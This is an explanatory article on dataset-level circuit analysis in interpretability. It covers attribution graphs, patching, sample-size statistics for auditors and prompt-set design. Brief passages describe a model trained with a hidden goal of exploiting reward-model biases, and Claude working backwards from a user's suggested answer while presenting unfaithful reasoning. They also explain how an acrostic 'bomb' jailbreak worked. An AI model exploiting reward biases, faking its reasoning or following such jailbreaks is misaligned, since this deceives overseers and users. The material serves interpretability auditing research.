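# Dataset-level circuit analysis: finding the circuits a language model uses for a whole class of inputs

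## Circuits and attribution graphs

Dataset-level circuit analysis studies how a language model produces a behaviour across a whole class of inputs. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can follow. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation, made up of a small set of the model's parts and the connections between them, that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. Most circuit tracing explains a single output on a single prompt. In dataset-level analysis, researchers try to find out which circuits a model uses over many inputs of one kind, how often it uses each, and whether they cause the behaviour.

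### The transformer as a graph

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads first move information between token positions. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the vector's original size.

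Neither part overwrites the vector it starts from. Each reads the vector and adds its own output to it, so what sits at any position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the total after layer *i* as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads, m(i) is the output of its MLP block, and r(0) is the vector for the token itself. After the last layer the model converts the total into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the likeliest to come next.

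This addition makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. A head in layer 20 reads a sum to which every component in the layers below has contributed a term. Each unit of the model is a node, and the influence of one node on a later one is an edge. Edges only run forward, from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so the graph has no loops. It is also very dense, because in principle nearly every node can influence nearly every node above it. Finding a circuit means deciding which few of these connections matter for the behaviour being studied.

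### Patching and ablation

A common example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". To find the nodes responsible for that answer, researchers compare this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt, which is changed just enough to alter the right answer. Here the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "John". The two prompts differ in only one name, and all the other words are in the same positions.

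Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. In an example with invented numbers, the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3 on the clean prompt and falls short by 3 on the corrupted prompt. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one attention head's output with its output on the clean prompt. If the difference rises from −3 to 0, patching that head has restored half of the gap, and the head is a good candidate for the circuit. If the difference doesn't change, the head probably isn't a good candidate. To test an edge, the experimenter patches the head's output only in the input to one particular later node.

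The contrast between the two prompts limits what patching can find. When a sentence ends in "gave a drink to", some part of the model presumably raises the logits of names in general over those of places or verbs. That part behaves the same way on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, and it is left out of the circuit even if it is necessary.

Ablation removes a part of the model by setting its activation to zero, to an average over many prompts, or to a value from another prompt. Arora and colleagues use averages in their main experiments. They note that zero is simpler, but it can put the model into states unlike those in ordinary use, and then a drop in performance may reflect the unusual state more than the part's importance. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit gives the usual measure of faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only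 the circuit can still respond to the input.

Both operations require one run of the model per node and per prompt. This is manageable for a hundred or so attention heads, but 100,000 neurons and 1,000 prompts would require a hundred million runs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes early work that zeroed out every active unit in turn, and says this takes a lot of computation even for small models.

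Gradients can estimate the effects of patching with less computation. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slope of the output with respect to each node's activation. Multiplying that slope by the change patching would make to the activation gives an estimate of how much patching would change the output. An estimate like this of how much a node or edge contributed to an output on one prompt is called an attribution score. It is a linear extrapolation, so it is inaccurate where the model responds nonlinearly, and Hanna and colleagues rate gradient estimates of this kind as faster than patching but lower in quality. A sensible compromise is to score everything with gradients and then patch the highest-scoring nodes.

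### How to build an attribution graph

Patching can show that a node matters but not what it represents, and an attention head or MLP block may do many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, addresses both problems by building an attribution graph, which is the weighted graph of the nodes and edges that contributed to one output on one prompt.

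The first step in building an attribution graph is to replace the model's MLP blocks with units that are easier to interpret, called features. An auxiliary network, the cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of every MLP block using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its training objective penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to represent one concept. It reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which simplifies the resulting graphs a good deal. The original model with features in place of its MLP blocks is called the replacement model.

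The replacement is only a rough copy of the original model. On an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder had the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were limited to prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. The method therefore corrects the copy for each prompt under study. It adds an error term wherever the reconstruction differs from the true MLP output, and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The corrected version then matches the original's activations and outputs exactly.

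The authors acknowledge that matching the original model's outputs on one prompt does not guarantee matching its mechanisms. To test the graph, they increase or decrease a feature's activation in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. The results generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

Freezing has a further use, which is to make the edge weights simple. With the nonlinear parts held still, the input to each feature is a linear function of the activations of earlier features, and the weight of the edge from source *s* to target *t* is

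A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the sum of all the linear routes from source to target, through residual connections and frozen attention heads. A source with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation threshold applies. Each edge represents a direct effect, and influence that passes through a third feature appears as a path of two or more edges. A single backward pass from the target gives the direct effect of every earlier node on it.

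Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. One of the paper's examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. The features for each word contribute to features that promote its first letter in the correct position in the acronym. Those letter features contribute to "say DAG" features and also directly to the output.

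The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. The authors suspect that it acts mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method freezes and therefore can't explain. An attribution graph shows the information that a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. This leaves out much of what one would want to know about the IOI prompt, where much of the problem is which of two names to attend to. The graph also can't explain whatever flows from the error nodes, because they have no incoming edges.

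Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the algorithm's last step is to prune it by influence, which counts both a node's direct effect on the output and its effect along longer paths. The user chooses what share of the total influence to keep, and the algorithm discards the nodes and edges outside it. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand and name each group to make the simpler diagrams shown in papers.

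Hanna and colleagues turned this procedure into an open-source library, circuit-tracer, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools stopped at 2 billion. A user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. By default, the library explains the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten tokens or 95% of the total probability, whichever comes first. It can also explain the difference between two logits, as in the IOI example. To test an interpretation, the user can set any feature to a chosen value. The website Neuronpedia offers the same tracing without any code.

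### Heads, neurons or features

The choice of node largely determines the size of the graph. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads and one MLP block in each of its 32 layers, so a graph with these as nodes has 1,056 nodes, few enough to patch one by one. But such a graph can't separate different functions of the same head, which may matter for IOI and do something unrelated on computer code.

Neurons are a much finer unit. The same model has 14,336 of them per layer, or about 459,000 in all, and researchers usually count a neuron at each token position as a separate node, so a 20-token prompt has about nine million candidates. Learned features can be even more numerous (up to 30 million in the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku), but only roughly a hundred are active at any one position. This sparsity is their main advantage. Their drawbacks are the compute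 needed to train the transcoder and the error nodes that come with an imperfect copy.

For several years, most researchers assumed that neurons were too muddled to serve as nodes. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, where a model must continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into sparse features much as transcoders do. They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of prompts per pattern to find a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to evaluate it.

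Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the projection back down, as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that projection and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual gradient method, which needed ten backward passes in their set-up, with RelP, which needs only one and scores nodes more accurately. Together, these changes closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. Around 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

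This is good evidence that any comparison should include neurons. It is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the size comparison uses one templated grammar task and leaves out cross-layer transcoders. The edges are also less sparse than the nodes. With connections pruned as well, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, and the 23 with the most meaningful descriptions were then picked by hand. Steering most of the groups formed from these 23 up or down changed the answer as expected, which supports the labels on those groups but gives little evidence about the other 234 neurons.

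Nick Cammarata made a far broader claim in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation). Cammarata called the audit preliminary. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that reactions were divided. An OpenAI employee treated the work as historic, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it "not a significant update to the big picture" and thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose.

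The number of neurons that matter on each token is a more useful guide to graph size than the share of neurons with one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), then allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. In model families without routing, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, but the number rises, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. These figures are for text prediction in general, and a circuit for one behaviour can be far smaller, as the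 agreement task shows. Even so, tracing neurons in a larger model is likely to involve more candidates.

### One output and a class of inputs

An attribution graph is a per-prompt circuit, whatever its nodes are. The edge weights include the prompt's activations, the attention patterns come from the same prompt, and pruning keeps what mattered for that output. Changing the names in the IOI sentence changes all the numbers in the graph and perhaps which nodes survive pruning.

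"This model completes IOI sentences by such-and-such a route" is a claim about an input class. An input class is the set of inputs that a claim is about, stated as a distribution from which one can draw prompts. A class-level circuit explains how the model handles that class, using either one circuit or a small set of circuits with their frequencies. Older methods encouraged researchers to think about a class because they had to construct a dataset before they could find a circuit, whereas circuit-tracer needs only one prompt.

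The connections between features stay the same from one input to the next, so reading a class-level circuit directly from them would avoid the need for prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found these global weights often harder to interpret than attribution graphs because of interference between features, but they did get a usable account of how the model adds small numbers.

Two prompts may share a node without sharing a mechanism. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but a neuron's role can vary more across prompts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the token "John" both on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron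 would appear in the circuits for both prompts, but the rest of those circuits might have little in common.

After tracing the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues took one neuron from the group labelled "say a capital" and varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their capitals set. On most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is causal evidence about a class of inputs, but it covers only one neuron and one style of question, and it doesn't explain how the model answers the questions whose top answer did not change.

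## What one prompt can and cannot tell an auditor

An auditor of a language model has to decide whether the evidence supports a statement about how the model works. Often the statement is about a whole class of inputs and the evidence is one attribution graph. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes research into why a model made a particular decision from research into how it solved a general class of problems. It places work on circuits in the second group, although an attribution graph explains only a particular decision.

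### Four claims about a mechanism

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, describes a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't compute this cosine directly. The prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. According to the attribution graph, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's written reasoning consistently reached that answer instead.

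Let *p* be the share of prompts in a stated input class on which the model works backwards like this. An auditor could make four different claims about it:

- The mechanism exists, so *p* is greater than zero.
- It is common, so *p* is at least some stated value, such as 50%.
- It is absent, so *p* is zero or below a stated tolerance.
- It is the same across groups of inputs. For example, the model works backwards equally often, and through the same features, in English and in French.

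The cosine example shows that the mechanism exists, and the interventions make this finding fairly secure. The example doesn't establish any of the other claims. Even if an auditor had drawn the prompt at random, a mechanism used on only 5% of the class would have a 5% chance of appearing on it. One appearance therefore rules out only frequencies below 5%, at 95% confidence, and a failure to appear would rule out only frequencies above 95%. An auditor also can't compare English and French using a single prompt, because it belongs to only one of the groups.

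### How many prompts an auditor needs

If an auditor draws *n* independent random prompts from the class, and has a detector that never misses the mechanism, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a mechanism used on 5% of inputs, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing it once when 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. That requires *n* to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 prompts. Rarer mechanisms need many more:

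| Share of the class on which the model uses the mechanism | Chance of seeing it at least once in 20 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 98.8% | 14 |
| 5% | 64.2% | 59 |
| 1% | 18.2% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on *p* when the mechanism never appears. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the mechanism appears on none of 300 prompts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model uses it on at most about 1% of the class.

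No finite random sample can bring this bound to zero, so an auditor who claims the mechanism is absent has to state a tolerance. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how serious the harm is and how much the model is used. A model that receives a million such prompts a day could use the mechanism 10,000 times a day without contradicting the result.

It takes fewer prompts to show that a mechanism is common. If it appears on 30 of 50 random prompts, a 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from roughly 46% to 72%. That interval is wide, but it's enough to reject the idea that the mechanism is rare.

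Comparing groups can take many prompts. Suppose the model works backwards on 90% of English prompts and 60% of French ones. If the auditor tested one random prompt from each language, the two results would agree 58% of the time, and the auditor might conclude that there was no difference. With a hundred prompts per language, the auditor would typically see a gap of 30 percentage points, give or take 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 5%, the auditor would need about 430 prompts per language.

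Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and judged the three circuits to be very similar. Of the 27 features in the parts the circuits share, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The 10 is hard to interpret, because the graphs for two English prompts might differ just as much.

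The broader comparison has a baseline, which this one lacks. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and measured how much the features active on each paragraph overlapped with those active on its translations. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the middle layers were much less specific to one language than those near the input and output. This is evidence about a class of texts, but it shows only which features are active, not how the model uses them.

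### When the draws are not random or independent

The bounds apply only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations that used the Human/Assistant dialogue format, but in only 1 of 100 when the same questions and statements appeared without the format. An auditor would have correctly estimated the feature's frequency as close to zero in plain text or close to 100% in dialogues, depending on which they sampled.

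The example also shows why an auditor needs to define what counts as using a mechanism. In one conversation, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, a bias from its training. The pathway from the bias features to "chocolate" was weak in that graph, and several pathways that bypassed those features were stronger. Counting how often a feature is active will overstate its importance if the feature often contributes little.

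The bound also depends on how independent the prompts are. Suppose the auditor makes 300 prompts by filling each of 10 templates with 30 sets of names. If the template alone determines whether the model uses the mechanism, the sample contains only 10 independent draws, and finding no use of the mechanism bounds its frequency at about 26% instead of 1%. Real cases probably fall in between.

### When the detector misses

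The assumption of a perfect detector is the least realistic. If the method detects the mechanism on only a share *s* of the prompts where the model uses it, the chance of detecting it on a random prompt falls from *p* to *s* × *p*. With *s* at one half, the auditor needs 119 prompts instead of 59 to find a mechanism used on 5% of inputs, and finding nothing in 300 prompts gives an upper bound on *p* of about 2%.

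Nobody has a good general estimate of *s* for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, though they find this difficult to quantify precisely. Their figure makes a value of *s* near 1 implausible, but it isn't a measured detection rate.

In their study of rhyming poems, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". The researchers found planned words like these in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, they could not tell whether the transcoder lacked features for the planned words or the model wasn't planning.

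A different tool might have shown no planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports replicating the planning result on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders revealed the planning, but six methods that examine the residual stream did not. For those six methods, *s* was effectively zero, so a larger sample would not have helped.

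An auditor can also miss a mechanism by searching for one particular feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, because the transcoder had divided "say 'during'" among several narrower features. An auditor who took one of these features from a single graph and looked for it on other prompts would wrongly conclude that the mechanism was often absent.

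Misses also tend to cluster on certain kinds of prompt, which makes them harder to correct for. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the tokens after option B. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the choice depended on attention patterns, which the method freezes. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the output depends on a feature being suppressed. An auditor looking for deliberate evasion would be especially interested in prompts like the scrambled one, where *s* may be far below its average.

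A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag a mechanism on about three of 300 prompts even if the model never used it. So a claim that the mechanism exists needs an intervention on the original model as well as a graph.

Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their methods to look for a problem and found none, they would expect this to provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. For example, suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and the investigation would find that mechanism, if it exists, a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. A clean result would lower the probability only to 7.7%.

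### How published graphs are chosen

Published examples are chosen selectively. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and "a biased sample". They selected cases where the tools worked and the mechanism was interesting, and they ran most of their validation experiments only after choosing the cases. Interventions can confirm that a mechanism operates in the chosen case, but they can't correct for the selection bias.

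The table above illustrates how much selection matters. A team that traces 59 prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a mechanism that the model uses on only 5% of inputs. The graph of that one example could look just as convincing as the graph of a mechanism that the model uses on nearly all inputs. To estimate how often the model uses a mechanism, a reader would need to know how the team chose its prompts, how many it traced and how many showed the mechanism.

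A large collection of single-prompt graphs doesn't by itself show which circuits a model uses for a whole class of inputs. In an August 2025 review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that users had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Those users chose prompts for their own reasons, so the prompts aren't obviously drawn from any one class.

### The missing global picture

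Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind wrote the review, and several of them had worked on the original papers. They describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", like a record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it computes *x* + *y*. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that circuit research should aim for interpretable units and connections that are valid globally, and that their own method falls short because it offers only "a locally valid attribution graph".

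Goodfire researchers studied how GPT-2, a small older model, continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a number above 11. One important feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, while others promoted larger numbers whatever the starting year. A trace of this one prompt can't distinguish the two kinds of feature, so an auditor has to look at prompts with other starting years. The researchers suggested that a family of graphs over many inputs could give a more global view.

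For addition, Ameisen and colleagues examined an entire class of inputs. They recorded feature activity on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with *a* and *b* from 0 to 99, so there was no sampling error within that class. They had first labelled the features from ordinary text examples and made many mistakes. For instance, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

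Analyzing more prompts can't make up for features that divide the computation badly. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables for particular combinations of digits. According to the review, transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometric structure. The review suggests merging graphs from many prompts, which it lists as an open question, or training new kinds of replacement model.

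### Where one prompt is enough

A single prompt is sometimes the right thing to study. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave one harmful answer needs to examine that conversation. How often the mechanism occurs is a separate question. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, investigated a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, in which the first letters of four words spelled "bomb". Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply before refusing.

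The graph indicated that the model had assembled the word letter by letter without ever representing its meaning, rather than understanding the request and failing to object. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature right after the word, the model could refuse immediately. An average over a thousand jailbreaks might well have hidden this explanation. But the jailbreak's success depended on its wording. Replacing "Mustard" with "Metabolism" in the four-word phrase made the model likely to refuse soon after it began to answer.

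One prompt can also refute a universal claim. Suppose a developer says that its model's explanations of its arithmetic always match its internal computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, but the graph showed one pathway estimating the size of the sum and another finding its last digit. One well-tested counterexample like this is enough to reject the developer's claim. Supporting the weaker claim that explanations match at least 99% of the time would take about 300 random prompts with no exceptions.

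Single graphs are also useful for suggesting hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours. At that rate, reading 300 graphs would take 300 to 600 hours. It makes more sense to trace a few prompts to learn what to look for, and then run a faster test on a fresh random sample. The researchers did something like this with poetry. They injected features for the planned words "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. This suggests that planned-word features can control the ending of many poems, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans without the intervention.

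## Defining the input class and building the prompt set

Before sampling prompts, researchers have to define the input class by deciding which texts it includes and how often each kind should appear. The question "How does the model work out who is receiving something?" is too broad to settle this, because it covers novels, emails and court transcripts in every language and leaves their proportions open. The choice of texts and proportions also limits the conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts used to produce them.

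### From a question to a distribution

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the IOI task to study GPT-2 small, and its dataset illustrates the main decisions. The researchers first narrowed the behaviour to sentences like the Mary and John example, in which one person gives or says something to another, no other people appear, and the recipient's name occurs only once.

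Next they chose an output to measure, mainly the logit difference between the two names. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The logit difference is suited to studying how the model chooses between the two names, but studying why it produces a name at all requires a different measure.

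The researchers then wrote 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. They used every template in both name orders, because if the indirect object always came first, a model that copied the first name would get every prompt right, and researchers couldn't tell this shortcut from the real task. With the orders balanced, the shortcut gets only half the prompts right. Varying the wording protects against rules that work for only one sentence, but several templates differ only in whether they open with "Then", "Afterwards" or "After the lunch", so the protection is weaker than 15 distinct sentences would give.

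Every filler is a single token, which keeps words in matching positions when researchers average over prompts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) applies a similar rule to patching, excluding pairs whose clean and corrupted versions differ in length. Such rules narrow the class because tokenizers tend to split names that are rare in English text. A circuit found with common English names is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles Nigerian or Welsh names.

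An auditor who wants a claim to cover several name groups, languages or prompt lengths should make each one a stratum, a subgroup with its own quota of prompts, because a random sample may contain too few of the rarer kinds to support conclusions about them. The auditor then has to weight each stratum's result by its share of real use. For example, if a model uses a mechanism on 80% of English prompts and 20% of French ones, and real use is 90% English and 10% French, the mechanism's overall frequency is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. An unweighted average of equal samples would give 50%.

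### What the corrupted prompt isolates

Since patching detects only differences between the two prompts, the choice of corrupted prompt settles much of what the circuit will contain. Here are four ways to corrupt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Change | Corrupted prompt | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Make the other person the giver | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name repeats, where it first appeared, and the right answer |
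| Bring in a third name | When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to | Whether any name repeats; there is no longer one right answer |
| Reverse the first two names | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Where the repeated name first appeared; the answer is still "Mary" |
| Replace both names throughout | When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to | Which names appear, and so the right answer; the pattern of repetition is the same |

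A component that only detects a repeated name behaves the same when Mary becomes the giver, so that contrast won't reveal it. Making Paul the giver removes the repetition, which changes the component's behavior and reveals it.

Wang and colleagues combined changes of this kind to study four attention heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. These heads could be signaling which name repeats, or where it first appeared. The researchers patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that reversed one signal or both. Reversing only the name's identity lowered the logit difference from its normal 3.55 to 1.77, reversing only its position lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. Position therefore matters more, although the heads carry both signals. Making Mary the giver reverses both, so researchers who used only that contrast would have found the large effect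 but could not have told how much each signal contributed.

Averaging raises the same issue less obviously. Replacing a head's output with an average removes whatever varies across the averaged prompts and keeps whatever is constant. A name repeats in every IOI prompt, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name repeats. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove that information, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They also averaged within each template, because the fifth word may be a name in one template and a verb in another. Their averages remove the information about repetition but keep the grammar, whereas setting the head's output to zero would have removed both.

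The same reasoning works for other tasks, such as completing "The Colosseum is in". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, or from "The Louvre is in" to find where it handles the landmark. They advise small changes for exploring what each part does, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit, so that the prompts test every variable in the proposed explanation. Another method adds random noise to the key words instead of replacing them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports that the two methods can pick out different heads, and recommends replacement because noise can push the model into states it wouldn't ordinarily enter.

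### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark builds its tasks

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on shared prompts with fixed contrasts. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for locating a single concept, such as the carried digit in a sum. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied both extensively, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had studied them less.

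| Task | Example | Size | Available contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 40,000 prompts | Eight combinations of changed names and name orders |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | About 75,000 | New numbers, or one digit or carry changed |
| Synthetic multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | 260 | New object or colour, answer moved, or option labels changed |
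| School science (the ARC dataset) | "How does a tiger get stripes?" | About 7,500 | Answer moved or option labels changed |

For IOI, the circuit track uses the third-name contrast. The paper states that "the counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent", using "counterfactual input" to mean a corrupted prompt. In its example, replacing a name with a random one turns IOI into choosing the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. The benchmark therefore fixes the pairing between each prompt and its corrupted versions, so that two methods can't be tested on different tasks under the same name.

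The model also has to be able to handle the corrupted prompts. Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered all the synthetic questions correctly when the options were labeled A to D, but only 52% when the labels were random letters such as E, Z, F and L. These figures are rough because the public test set has only 50 questions. Patching between these two kinds of prompt would often compare a question the model can answer with one it can't, and the difference might have little to do with letters.

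### Templates and text from real use

Templates are well suited to finding a mechanism because the researcher knows the right answer, controls what changes, and can make as many matched pairs as needed. But a circuit that appears on 90% of template sentences could appear on a much smaller share of the prompts users type.

Wang and colleagues showed that the difference matters by adding a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. GPT-2 small then assigned the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Some heads in the circuit also attended to the second "Mary", a repetition that their dataset never contained and their analysis didn't cover.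 Ordinary writing often repeats names, so a reader who took the circuit as an account of "how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects" would be applying it to many sentences outside the class.

Text sampled from real use can support a claim about real use if the sample is random and the rule for picking relevant texts is sound. The rule deserves as much scrutiny as a template because it can also narrow the input class. For example, a keyword search that finds only sentences containing "gave" limits the class to those sentences.

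Constructing the contrast is harder, because a sentence from a chat log has no ready-made corrupted version. MIB systematically swaps the subject matter of its synthetic questions, but its science questions vary too much for this, so their corrupted versions only move or relabel the answer options. A question about why tigers have stripes, for example, requires the same fact in both versions. A circuit found this way therefore probably covers how the model tracks and reports the correct option better than how it retrieves the fact that tigers inherit their stripes.

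Using both kinds of text makes sense because templates can show what the mechanism is, and a random sample of natural text can then show how often the model uses it. If the second step is impractical, the claim should be limited to the templates.

### Ways a prompt set can mislead

Researchers often discard the prompts that the model gets wrong, because they can't study how a model does a task on prompts where it fails. In the concept-locating track, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model answers the original or any corrupted version used incorrectly. This filtering narrows the input class to prompts the model gets right, sometimes by a lot. Llama 3.1 8B gets 79% of the harder science questions right and Gemma 2 2B gets 59%, so filtering on the original question alone would remove about a fifth of the set for Llama and about two fifths for Gemma.

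The number of prompts removed can also depend on how a correct answer is defined. On the benchmark's IOI prompts, Llama 3.1 8B produced the right name as its next token 71% of the time, but always ranked it above the wrong name. Requiring the right name as the next token would therefore discard 29% of the prompts, while requiring only that it rank above the wrong name would discard none.

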